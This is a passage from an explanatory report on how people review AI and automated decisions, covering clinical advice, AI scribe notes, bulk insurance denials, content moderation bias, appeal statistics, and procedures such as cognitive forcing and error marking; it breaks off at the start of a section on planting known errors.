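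To find out how, Sivaraman and colleagues arranged the main treatments in a grid, with four options for fluid and three for vasopressors. A treatment was adjacent to the recommended one if it differed by one step in either fluid or vasopressors, but not both. For example, if the AI recommended up to a litre of fluid and one vasopressor, giving the same amount of fluid without a vasopressor was adjacent.

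Doctors who saw a recommendation chose that exact treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for unaided doctors. The increase was similar for good and poor recommendations, which suggests some deference. The share who chose a treatment adjacent to the recommended one stayed at about 33% overall, but it fell from 48.7% to 21.3% with good recommendations and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% with poor ones. The rise on its own could be due to chance. An agreement rate would count all the adjacent choices as rejected advice.

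Sivaraman and colleagues think that a surprising recommendation made doctors reconsider the case and then adopt part of the advice. These doctors seem to have used the advice as one piece of evidence, which is neither substitution nor simple deference. A few wrote that it had made them think harder, but most comments didn't mention this. The study had only six cases, so the benefit may also depend on where the best treatments happened to lie in the grid. Specialists judged which treatments were best, and no patient outcomes confirmed their judgment.

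An agreement rate would also miss the harm that advice about what to avoid could do. When the AI's list of treatments to avoid was poor, doctors who saw it chose treatments on the list 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% for unaided doctors. Some had apparently rejected a good treatment because the AI advised against it.

### Notes of a patient's visit

Some doctors now use AI "scribes", which record a consultation, turn the speech into text and draft a note for the doctor to approve. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies, reports that invented content appeared in 1.47% of sentences in the notes and omissions affected 3.45% of sentences in the transcripts. 44% of the inventions and 16.7% of the omissions could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

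Suppose a conversation has 100 sentences and the note has 30. At these rates, the average note would contain about 0.4 invented sentences, 0.2 of them serious, and about 3.5 omissions, 0.6 of them serious. Serious omissions would be about three times as common as serious inventions, even though an omission is less likely to be serious.

Omissions are also harder to see. A doctor who confirms that each sentence in the draft is true has checked for inventions, but if the draft left out a drug allergy the patient mentioned, every sentence can still be true. Checking for accuracy is therefore a weak test of whether the note is complete. To notice the gap, the doctor has to remember the allergy or go back to the recording. O'Kane and colleagues report that AI-written notes tend to score higher for organisation and readability than for accuracy, so a reviewer who judges a note by how orderly it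 looks would often approve a faulty one. Their review doesn't establish that doctors judge this way. It also cites a comparison in which AI omitted less than clinicians did but invented more, so having clinicians write the notes would not solve the problem of omissions.

O'Kane and colleagues write that human review reduces clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which studied 217 notes that doctors dictated in 2016, before AI scribes existed. Professional transcriptionists corrected the software's text before the doctors saw it.

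| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition software | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After a transcriptionist's corrections | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| Signed by the doctor | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists cut significant errors by 91%, and the doctors then roughly halved the errors that remained. This is good evidence that review can work, but most of the improvement came from people whose whole job was to correct the text. With an AI scribe, the draft usually goes straight to the doctor. Doctors might catch more than half of the errors in an uncorrected draft, since the transcriptionists had presumably removed the easiest ones. On the other hand, dictation software only reproduces the doctor's words, while a scribe also selects what to include.

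One error that survived every stage involved a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid. The doctor had dictated a dose every four hours as needed for pain, but the signed note left out "as needed". Another 16 signed notes still had blanks, which transcriptionists leave where they can't make out a word, and in three of these the missing word was clinically significant. A blank is obvious to anyone who reads the page, so some of these doctors probably signed without reading.

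### Insurance denials signed in bulk

The clearest evidence of approval without review comes from health insurance. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), a claims-processing program that let doctors at the American insurer Cigna reject claims on medical grounds without opening patients' files. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit", a quotation that also appears in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. The doctor said 50 claims took ten seconds.

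At that average, 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending two minutes on each file would have taken 10,000 hours. A doctor can't judge in 1.2 seconds whether a patient needed a test, and can hardly judge anything easier about the patient either, so the doctors weren't substituting an easier check for the real one. Trust in the program may have made them more comfortable about signing, but the process didn't require them to look at evidence that could have contradicted the program. The figures don't measure how many denials were wrong, since a claim can fail to meet a policy's terms whether or not a doctor reads the file.

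Cigna replied that it created the system to approve claims faster for certain routine screenings. A later ProPublica article, reposted by the doctors' campaign group PNHP, describes a different problem with Cigna's individual reviews. Dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance. A former Cigna doctor recalled colleagues complaining, "We can't do these cases in four minutes." Reviewers in that position may open the file and fall back on surface checks, and more time could help them, but it would not help a doctor who never opens the file.

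Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. They accused it of breaking state rules that require a "thorough, fair, and objective" review, according to The Hospitalist. Cigna argued that they offered no facts showing an unlawful scheme, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims* reports. In March 2025, the judge let part of the case proceed but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, allowing the patients to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He also dismissed three plaintiffs' claims because, by Cigna's account, PxDx had not evaluated their cases, Courthouse News reported.

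In its formal answer that May, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". In August 2026, Cigna and two named plaintiffs asked for more time in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp Joint Stipulation* (2026). They had not yet argued whether the case should become a class action, and the court had not decided whether signing denials in bulk counts as a review.

After the 2025 ruling, the insurance broker NFP wrote that several state legislatures were considering rules on AI in coverage decisions. But many states already required a doctor to review medical denials while Cigna's doctors were signing them in batches. A new law requiring a doctor's decision could leave that process almost unchanged unless it also made the doctor open the file or made the insurer measure how many of its denials were wrong.

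## Content moderation: words and dialect in place of meaning

Social media platforms also ask people to check a machine's first decision. Software scans posts, removes some and sends others to a content moderator, who decides, often within seconds, whether each breaks a rule. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), automation accounted for 81% of removals of ordinary Facebook posts in the European Union in the first half of 2025. It accounted for 99% of spam removals, but only 49% of removals for hateful conduct and 11% for violence and incitement. People therefore make many of the decisions that depend on an author's intent, target and context. For example, someone who shares a video of a man harassing a woman on a bus may be mocking her or condemning him. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked the company in *Case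 Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* to give reviewers clearer guidance on posts that raise awareness of such harassment.

A moderator who can't work out what a post means can answer an easier question instead, such as whether it contains a word from a list of slurs, whether it looks like posts the platform removed before, or whether the software flagged it. Some of Meta's reviewers have a tool that highlights slurs, which makes checking for them easier still.

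Listed words are weak evidence of hate speech. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) describes a set of 24,783 tweets that other researchers gathered by starting from 1,000 terms in an online database of hate speech. The database included "bird" and "yankees". Raters labelled only 1,430 of the tweets, about 6%, as hate speech, and most of the rest as merely offensive. Software that scores whole posts makes similar mistakes. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), an average of 38% of the tweets with the highest hate scores were profane or aggressive but did not target a protected group.

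### Offensive words and who is speaking

Sap and colleagues studied the raters whose labels train such software. In two large sets of labelled tweets, they estimated from each tweet's vocabulary how likely it was to be in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. This probability correlated with the label "offensive" in one set (0.42) and "abusive" in the other (0.35). Models trained on the labels learned the association. One marked 46% of the inoffensive tweets in the dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English.

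These correlations alone don't prove that the raters were wrong, since the tweets in the dialect may have been ruder than the others. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which the tweets stayed the same and only the information about them changed. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged 1,351 tweets, with five judgements per tweet in each condition. For tweets in African American English, they answered "yes" at these rates:

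| What raters saw | Could offend someone | Offends the rater |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet alone | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet and its likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The tweet and its author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Information about dialect or race clearly reduced judgements that a tweet could offend someone. Only information about race clearly reduced the raters' own offence.

The words were identical in all three conditions. If raters change their verdict when they learn who is probably speaking, those without that information were probably judging the words without considering the speaker, even though the speaker often matters. In African American English, for example, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, scored the first sentence 95% for toxicity and the second 6%.

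The experiment can't fully separate substitution from a lack of information. Its instructions also told the informed raters that certain words are harmless in the dialect. Some may have learned something new, while others may have given the answer the researchers seemed to want or tried not to look prejudiced. A better test of substitution would ask raters to consider who might be speaking without telling them anything else. Fewer "yes" answers also don't necessarily mean more accurate ratings, because nobody had established which tweets were really offensive.

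Later work supports the link between dialect and labels. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained a model on each of five labelled sets of tweets, and all five predicted abuse substantially more often in African American English. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) examined the raters' beliefs. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), it found that raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call the dialect toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. Checking for listed words can't explain this difference between raters, because a list gives the same result whoever applies it.

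Telling such raters the dialect might not help. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that it can sometimes reinforce their biases. Neither Davidson and colleagues nor *Annotators with Attitudes* repeated the experiment with dialect information, so they provide more evidence that raters judge dialect in place of meaning than that telling them the dialect corrects this.

### When people see the machine's label first

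*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI advice affects people who report illegal posts. The 450 participants were ordinary users in Germany, not moderators. Each reviewed 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to choose the German legal provision that an illegal post broke. One group had no AI help, another saw a single suggested provision with a short reason, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions. Each person with AI help got correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on the other.

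| Form of AI help | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against several provisions | 82.0% | 74.0% |

The drop from 86.7% to 46.0% may partly reflect how much correct suggestions helped, as well as how much wrong ones misled. Wrong suggestions misled people most when they were plausible, such as a law on incitement when the law on hate speech applied. One would expect this if people checked that the suggestion sounded relevant without comparing the post with the law.

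At these rates, a single suggestion would produce more correct reports overall if the AI were wrong less than about 14% of the time, and arguments would do better above that. But the 4.7-percentage-point difference when the AI was right could be due to chance, in which case arguments might be better at almost any error rate. Arguments also took longer, a median of 236 seconds against 204 when the AI was right, and moderators rarely have that long. They didn't improve participants' written reasons for their reports, which independent coders rated about the same in all three groups.

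People can also treat a label on an image as evidence about the claim posted with it. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), people judged claims in posts with images, some of which were labeled "AI-generated". The pattern of right and wrong answers was consistent with their relying on the label to judge the claim. But a claim can be true or false whether or not its image is AI-generated.

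### Human review that repeats the mistake

The Oversight Board's *Stop "Algospeak" Including Emojis Used for Hate Speech* describes two racist posts that contained no slur. One, from Brazil, showed a film scene in which two characters argue over who owns a monkey. Added text labeled the characters Barcelona and Real Madrid and referred to boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football, and the caption was a monkey emoji. The other, a comment on an Irish video against racism, used monkey emojis to refer to Black people. Meta's software identified both posts but took no action, and human reviewers left them up after users appealed. Meta removed them only after the Board took the cases.

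Meta says reviewers should consider a post's images, captions and surrounding conversation. It is unclear from the cases whether these reviewers looked for slurs, deferred to the software or failed to recognise the insult. Meta now also uses large language models for second opinions, but mainly on posts that other software has flagged for removal. That may prevent wrongful removals, but it would do little to catch posts like these, which the software had left up.

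Software that removes images because they match earlier removals can also repeat human mistakes. Popular Science's *Facebook's automated image removal system is flawed, says Oversight Board* describes a cartoon that Meta wrongly added to a bank of banned images, after which software removed copies of it. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% succeeded, but this didn't correct the bank, and the cartoon stayed there until the Oversight Board took up a case.

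Moderators sometimes lack the rule they need. In a case about a post on Abdullah Öcalan, the imprisoned Kurdish leader, the Board found that guidance on an important exception had been lost for three years, as The Verge reported. The Board chooses its cases, so they show how review can fail but not how often it does.

### What platforms report

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, the first to use a common template. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100%, a precision of 96% (the share of removed posts that broke a rule) and a recall of 52% (the share of rule-breaking posts that the software removed).

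Accuracy can be almost perfect while recall is poor, because most posts are harmless. Suppose 100 of a million posts break a rule, and the software removes 52 of those 100 and two harmless posts. It classifies 99.995% of posts correctly but misses nearly half of the violations.

Comparing platforms is even harder. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' posts and 99.96% for advertisements, and Trujillo and colleagues question whether the two can be compared. All these figures measure the software's performance, so they can't show how often moderators wrongly approve its flags.

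Appeals reveal more about human review. The Meta report for the first half of 2025 gives these figures for Facebook posts:

| Reason for removal | Complaints | Posts restored after a complaint | Restored posts per 100 complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 396,344 | 218,366 | 55 |
| Bullying and harassment | 312,166 | 54,020 | 17 |
| Violence and incitement | 120,055 | 19,443 | 16 |
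| Hateful conduct | 197,216 | 22,804 | 12 |
| All reasons | 2,253,559 | 786,034 | 35 |

The last column is approximate because some restored posts belong to complaints from earlier periods. The European Commission reports that users across platforms have appealed 165 million decisions internally and won 30% of those appeals.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes people in the EU brought to this independent, certified body. In more than two-thirds of its hate speech decisions, the centre found that platforms had left up hateful content against their own policies, according to The Register's *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*. By contrast, Facebook removed content after only about 10% of complaints about posts it had left up, but that figure covers every kind of rule, and the few people who go to an outside body may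 have stronger cases. The centre's first report also counted a decision as overturned if the centre ruled for the user because the platform hadn't sent the content, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*.

### What appeals can measure

A reversal rate is not an error rate, because many people never appeal and those who do may not be typical. But reversals can establish a minimum number of errors. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, give the bound as

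F ≥ (1 − ε)R,

where F is the number of wrongful removals, R is the number of those same removals that the platform later reversed, and ε is the share of reversals that weren't real admissions of error, such as gestures of goodwill. "Wrongful" means wrong by the platform's own rules, applied to the same evidence.

In their example, a platform that aims for an error rate of at most 3% makes a million removals and reverses 47,000 of them. The target allows 30,000 errors, so the platform has missed it unless more than 36% of the reversals weren't real admissions of error. This is true even if few people appeal, because errors that nobody appeals can only add to the total.

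Meta reports that it restored 23.1% of the Facebook posts in Italian that its software had removed, compared with 5.9% in Slovenian. If three quarters of the Italian restorations corrected mistakes, at least 17% of the Italian removals were wrong. Italian speakers may appeal more often, though, so the gap between the languages doesn't prove that the software is worse at Italian.

A low reversal rate doesn't show that moderation is good. If the software and the appeal reviewer both mistake a harmless dialect word for abuse, the reviewer upholds the removal and the error is not counted in R. The low rate for hateful conduct could mean that those removals were more often right, or that second reviewers repeated the original mistakes. Appeal reviewers may also lack context. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports that Facebook's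 and Instagram's appeal systems do not appear to let users add explanations or evidence.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't define "accuracy", so a platform could calculate it as the share of decisions that nobody overturned. Rejecting more appeals would then improve the figure without correcting any decisions. To estimate the errors that appeals miss, a platform has to check a random sample of decisions. If the checkers share the original reviewers' assumptions about dialect, they will miss the same errors.

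### When a word list is enough

When a rule bans specific words, a moderator who looks for those words is checking the target attribute, not substituting an easier one. This is the case when a children's game bans certain swear words from its chat.

Even where meaning matters, a word list can be the better choice if delay does more harm than mistakes. Most of the harm from a hateful post comes from people seeing it, and careful review takes many moderators. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* estimates that about 1,000 moderators, working first on the posts most likely to be hateful and widely seen, could prevent much of the exposure to hate in German, while Arabic would need at least ten times as many. A platform without enough moderators has to leave more posts up or act on a simpler signal than meaning.

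Lists are also more consistent than personal judgement. In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, two raters agreed only 76% of the time on whether a tweet could offend someone, whereas two people looking for the same word should nearly always agree. Users can also learn in advance which words to avoid, though those who want to insult people can then switch to emojis. A consistent rule can still be unfair to speakers of a dialect in which a listed word is harmless.

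The case for automatic removal is therefore strongest when a word has few harmless uses and authors can quickly get a wrongly removed post restored. For other words, a platform can use the list only to choose which posts a moderator reads. A harmless post that contains a listed word then takes some of a moderator's time, but it stays up as long as the moderator judges it by its meaning.

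## Review procedures that make people examine the claim itself

An organisation can change the reviewer's task, since general warnings do little to make people check more carefully. It can have a reviewer record her own answer before seeing the AI's, mark each error instead of giving one score, or supply the passage that supports a claim. It can also hide features that might serve as a proxy, such as who or what produced an output, and it can plant known errors and count how many she catches. These procedures address different causes of false acceptance.

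### Recording an answer before seeing the AI's

In the most direct form of cognitive forcing, a reviewer examines the case and records her answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. She can then keep her answer or change it. This is meant to stop the AI's answer from becoming her starting point. Her employer can also compare the two recorded answers to count how often the AI's advice turned a right answer into a wrong one, and how often it corrected a wrong one.

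Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but for a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. It might overlook the rice and suggest replacing the broccoli. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it.

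| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Identified it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the AI's wrong choice instead | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but people with no AI still did far better when the AI was wrong. Forcing also didn't improve overall performance, so participants presumably did slightly worse with it when the AI was right. The averages imply that they identified the ingredient about 67% of the time then, compared with 72% for those who saw the suggestion at once. Forcing is therefore most useful when the AI is often wrong, or when following bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice.

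Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three kinds of forcing and found no significant differences between them, so the experiment doesn't show that recording an answer first works better than a 30-second wait. They also report that forcing helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than others on the complete task, which included choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, success on that task rose from 2% to 11% in that group and from 3% to 6% among the rest, though the second rise could be due to chance. But both groups improved by a similar amount at identifying the ingredient to remove.

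In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) found no benefit from having people give their own answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. They recruited 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors in training and 11 experienced doctors, who each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but then made it fail more and more often, so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard each recording, and the others gave their own answer first.

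Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, people who recorded their own answer first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's recommendation first. The initial answers of the people who answered first were about equally accurate in all four blocks, so their decline came from changes they made after seeing the recommendation.

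Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants came to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Their confidence in their initial answers fell before their trust in the AI did, although their accuracy did not fall. Only six of the 48 participants reported without prompting that the system had become less reliable. Someone who keeps disagreeing with a system that is supposedly 96% accurate may reasonably conclude that the mistakes are her own. Recording an answer first could strengthen this effect, because it makes every disagreement explicit.

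The last block is hard to interpret because the researchers changed two things at once. They made every recommendation wrong and, as an extra sign of malfunction, paired each heart sound with the visual trace of a different recording, so they can't tell which change mattered more. The 12.5-point difference between the groups is also uncertain, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way, because each group had only 24 people and scores varied widely. The experiment is therefore better evidence that forcing failed to help than that it did harm.

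Other medical trials are discouraging. *From Tool to Teammate* tested a customised GPT system with 70 clinicians. Those who saw its opinion first averaged 85% on diagnostic cases, and those who gave their own first averaged 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average with traditional resources was 75%. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three forms of forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

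The results may differ because some disagreements were easier to settle than others. Someone who doubted the advice about a meal could look at the photograph again and find the rice, but a doctor who replays a faint heart sound may hear the same ambiguous noise. If so, forcing helps mainly when reviewers have a check that could settle the question and would otherwise skip it. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* fits this explanation. Its participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected short texts, with AI suggestions. A partial explanation, meant to make people work out the rest, reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation. A full explanation reduced it more, perhaps because it made errors easier to see.

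Recording an answer first also doesn't help a reviewer who is answering an easier question than the real one. An editor who judges a claim by whether its link works will record "true" whether or not she has seen the AI's verdict. The procedure is also slow, because the reviewer has to do much of the work the AI was supposed to save. For a long report, she can instead write down a few facts she expects a correct version to contain, which takes less time and gives her something specific to compare with the report.

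### Marking each error instead of giving one score

Marking errors makes raters look for particular faults, whereas giving a single quality score lets them combine accuracy, fluency and general impression in any proportion. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) used error marking to re-examine entries from a 2020 machine translation competition. Professional translators compared each passage with the original, highlighted every error and labelled it by severity and category, such as mistranslation or grammar. A major error counted for 5 points and most minor errors for 1, while a passage too garbled to analyse counted for 25. One reversed negation and two awkward phrases would give 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 points, and elegant wording elsewhere in the passage couldn't reduce that total.

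The resulting rankings differed sharply from the competition's.

| Entry | Original competition | Professionals giving one score | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation, Chinese to English | 9th of 9 | 2nd of 10 | 2nd of 10 |
| DiDi's system, Chinese to English | 2nd of 9 | 9th of 10 | 9th of 10 |
| Human paraphrase, English to German | 10th of 10 | 3rd of 10 | 3rd of 10 |
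| OPPO's system, English to German | 2nd of 10 | 5th of 10 | 5th of 10 |

But error marking probably doesn't explain most of the change. Other professionals gave the same translations a single score from 0 to 6, and their ranking was nearly identical to the one from error marking. The competition had used crowd workers for Chinese to English and a mix of researchers and translators for English to German. The crowd workers also compared each entry with another English translation instead of the Chinese original. A different scoring form wouldn't let reviewers check the meaning if they can't read the original.

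The choice of method may matter more for single outputs, which most reviewers are asked to approve. For individual passages, the professionals' single scores and error marks had a rank correlation of only about 0.5. Different translators used each method, so part of this disagreement came from differences between the translators.

Error marking still misses a lot. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) had new annotators repeat the procedure on English-to-German translations that others had already marked. The new annotators marked an average of 0.53 errors per passage, compared with 3.37 the first time. They used different software and saw the documents in a different order, but the sixfold difference suggests that annotators vary greatly in what they notice or bother to mark. When the same annotators repeated their own work two months later, only about 29% of the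 errors overlapped.

Reviewers can catch more errors when they check a passage a second time. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, gave professional translators error marks from an earlier round to correct, without saying who had made them. Translators who got their own marks back deleted about 10% of them and added new ones equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese to English and 41% for English to German, so most of the benefit came from finding errors they had missed. Comparing two translations side by side can also expose missed errors. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) describes a check of 50 Chinese-to-English passages, in which many of the accuracy errors annotators found side by side had gone unmarked when they saw one translation at a time. A difference between two versions shows the reader where to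 look, though it won't reveal an error both versions share.

Missing content is a particular problem because reviewers have no text to highlight, so Kocmi and colleagues added a special mark for omissions. An organisation that reviews AI summaries could do the same, or have reviewers start from the source and list what the summary should contain.

Detailed marking takes time and skill. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that it can cost up to ten times as much per passage as a single score. They tested a simpler version in which annotators mark errors and their severity, but not their categories, and then give an overall score. The typical annotator needed 34 seconds per paragraph instead of 49, and the method ranked translation systems about equally well. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) reports that having AI suggest the marks cut the time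 per marked error from 71 seconds to 31, and that annotators showed little sign of deferring to the suggestions.

Where reviewers can't easily highlight errors, they can instead use a *rubric*, a list of separate criteria. For the summary of the drug trial, they might check whether the number of deaths in each group matches the results table, whether the summary names the right comparison group, and whether it mentions serious side effects. Each of these questions is easier to answer than "Is this summary accurate?", and together they cover more of that question than a general impression does.

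A rubric can still lead reviewers to check proxies. For example, "Does every claim have a citation?" only checks that citations are present. Before adding a criterion, the rubric's writer can ask how many wrong outputs would satisfy it. Rubrics also don't cover errors that nobody anticipated. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, a blog post on the University of New Hampshire's website, cites research by Shankar and colleagues showing that people refine their criteria as they grade, because some criteria become clear only once they see particular outputs. Testing the rubric on real outputs and letting reviewers report faults that no criterion covers would reduce this problem.

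Applying a checklist too literally causes the opposite mistake, rejecting good work. *Benefits of Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Clinical Record Rubric Evaluation* reports that GPT-4 graded medical students' reports more harshly than experts did. The researchers blamed its literal use of the checklist, which left no room for acceptable differences in wording. A human reviewer without medical knowledge could easily make the same mistake.

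### Requiring the passage that supports a claim

Under an evidence requirement, a reviewer can't approve a claim until she has copied the supporting passage into the form. She has to open the source, find the passage, and compare it with the claim, including any conditions and exceptions.

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalCiteTrust*, divide this comparison into three parts for legal research reports. *Existence* means the cited law or case is real, *fidelity* means the report describes it accurately, and *applicability* means it supports the particular claim. Suppose a report cites a real law for the claim that tenants may end a lease on 30 days' notice. If the law allows this only when the home is unfit to live in, the citation passes the existence check but fails on fidelity. If the report describes that condition correctly but applies the law to a shop lease, the citation fails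 on applicability.

Li and colleagues tested how much the extra checks add. An AI system with legal search tools wrote reports on 72 Chinese legal research tasks. A language model then revised the reports, using the results of either an existence check alone or checks for existence, fidelity and applicability. Each citation's trust score is the product of its scores on these three checks, so a zero on any of them makes the trust score zero.

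| Version of the reports | Existence | Fidelity | Applicability | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.911 | 0.920 | 0.875 | 0.743 |
| Revised after the existence check | 0.998 | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.813 |
| Revised after all three checks | 0.984 | 0.971 | 0.929 | 0.888 |

The existence check made almost every citation real but left fidelity and applicability slightly lower than before. It closed about 27% of the gap between the original trust score and a perfect one, while the full check closed about 56%. A law firm that only looks up whether each case exists would catch the kind of invented citations that have led to court sanctions but would miss most problems with real ones.

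This comparison probably overstates the benefit of the full check. The model that revised the reports received feedback on the same three properties that determined the trust score, so some improvement was likely. The revised reports also contained less legal support, which fell from 0.486 to 0.449 after the existence check and to 0.422 after the full check. Deleting a doubtful citation raises the average without giving the reader a better citation. Because AI did both the checking and the revising, the experiment shows what each check can reveal but not how reliably human reviewers would carry it out.

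Evidence from people is less direct. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites research by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers when the answers listed sources. The AI did not explain how those sources supported its answers, so readers had to work that out or take it on trust. The experiment with random links suggested that people often take it on trust. Requiring a passage would at least make them open the source, though none of these studies tested whether they would then catch more errors.

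Reviewers can meet a requirement to quote a supporting passage without checking the claim. Someone in a hurry may search the source for a keyword and paste the first sentence that contains it, or accept a quotation that the AI selected. Even an accurate quotation can mislead if the next paragraph of the source contradicts it. A stricter requirement could also include the passage that counts most strongly against the claim, which would give reviewers a reason to read further.

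Checking every claim in this way is slow. If a report contains 20 claims and each check takes five minutes, the reviewer needs an hour and 40 minutes. Checking four claims at random takes 20 minutes, but if two of the 20 are wrong, she has only a 37% chance of picking at least one of them:

1 − (18/20 × 17/19 × 16/18 × 15/17) ≈ 0.37.

A reviewer who checks a random sample of claims can improve on this by first checking the claims that would change a decision if they were false. The random sample is still useful for estimating how often the system's claims are wrong, since claims chosen for their importance may have an unusual error rate.

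### Hiding labels and style

If reviewers respond to a feature that has no bearing on whether an output is true, an organisation can remove that feature before review. It can hide whether a person or an AI wrote a text, give all answers the same layout, or replace visible web addresses with numbers. This prevents the feature from influencing reviewers' votes, whereas style control corrects for its influence statistically after people have voted.

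The stated source of a recommendation can affect how fully experts correct it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's work already scored 5 out of 10. The score was always wrong, since some teachers saw work that deserved 8 and others saw work that deserved 2. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the score and the other half that an AI had. Each teacher also saw which of the student's five answers were correct, so the fair score was easy to work out.

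When the score was too harsh, teachers' own grades averaged 1.4 points from the fair score if a colleague had supposedly given the 5, and 1.6 points if an AI had. After adjusting for teachers' characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.3 points, or 22% of the gap under the colleague label. When the score was too generous, the averages were 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for an AI, a difference that could easily be chance. Teachers were therefore less willing to overrule the AI than a colleague when the score was too harsh, but they didn't defer to the AI in general.

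The reason is unclear. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers' views of the grader's competence, but they asked for these views after the grading. Teachers also considered the AI less able than a colleague on average, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The effect also varies between tasks, since labels made little difference in the earlier experiments with doctors and developers.

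Hiding the AI label would have solved only a small part of the teachers' problem. Even when the score came from a colleague, nearly half of the original three-point error remained. The score of 5 itself seems to have influenced them more than its source did. Hiding the score until teachers had given their own might have helped more, though people can still abandon a good first answer, as the heart-sound experiment showed.

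Hiding a feature can also remove useful information, such as the dialect of a tweet. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that a system often invents dates can check dates first. One way to decide whether to hide a feature is to ask whether a careful expert would use it to judge the target attribute. An expert checking a medical claim does not need bold headings, but does need to know whether the evidence comes from a randomised trial or an advertisement.

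Style is harder to hide than a label because hiding it requires rewriting the text. A rewrite that turns "may reduce deaths" into "reduces deaths" changes the claim, and an AI that smooths every answer could also remove contradictions that would have exposed an error. Changing only fonts, headings and layout is safer, but it leaves tone and length, two of the features most likely to mislead raters. Hiding style therefore works best together with a procedure that requires evidence.

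### Planting known errors

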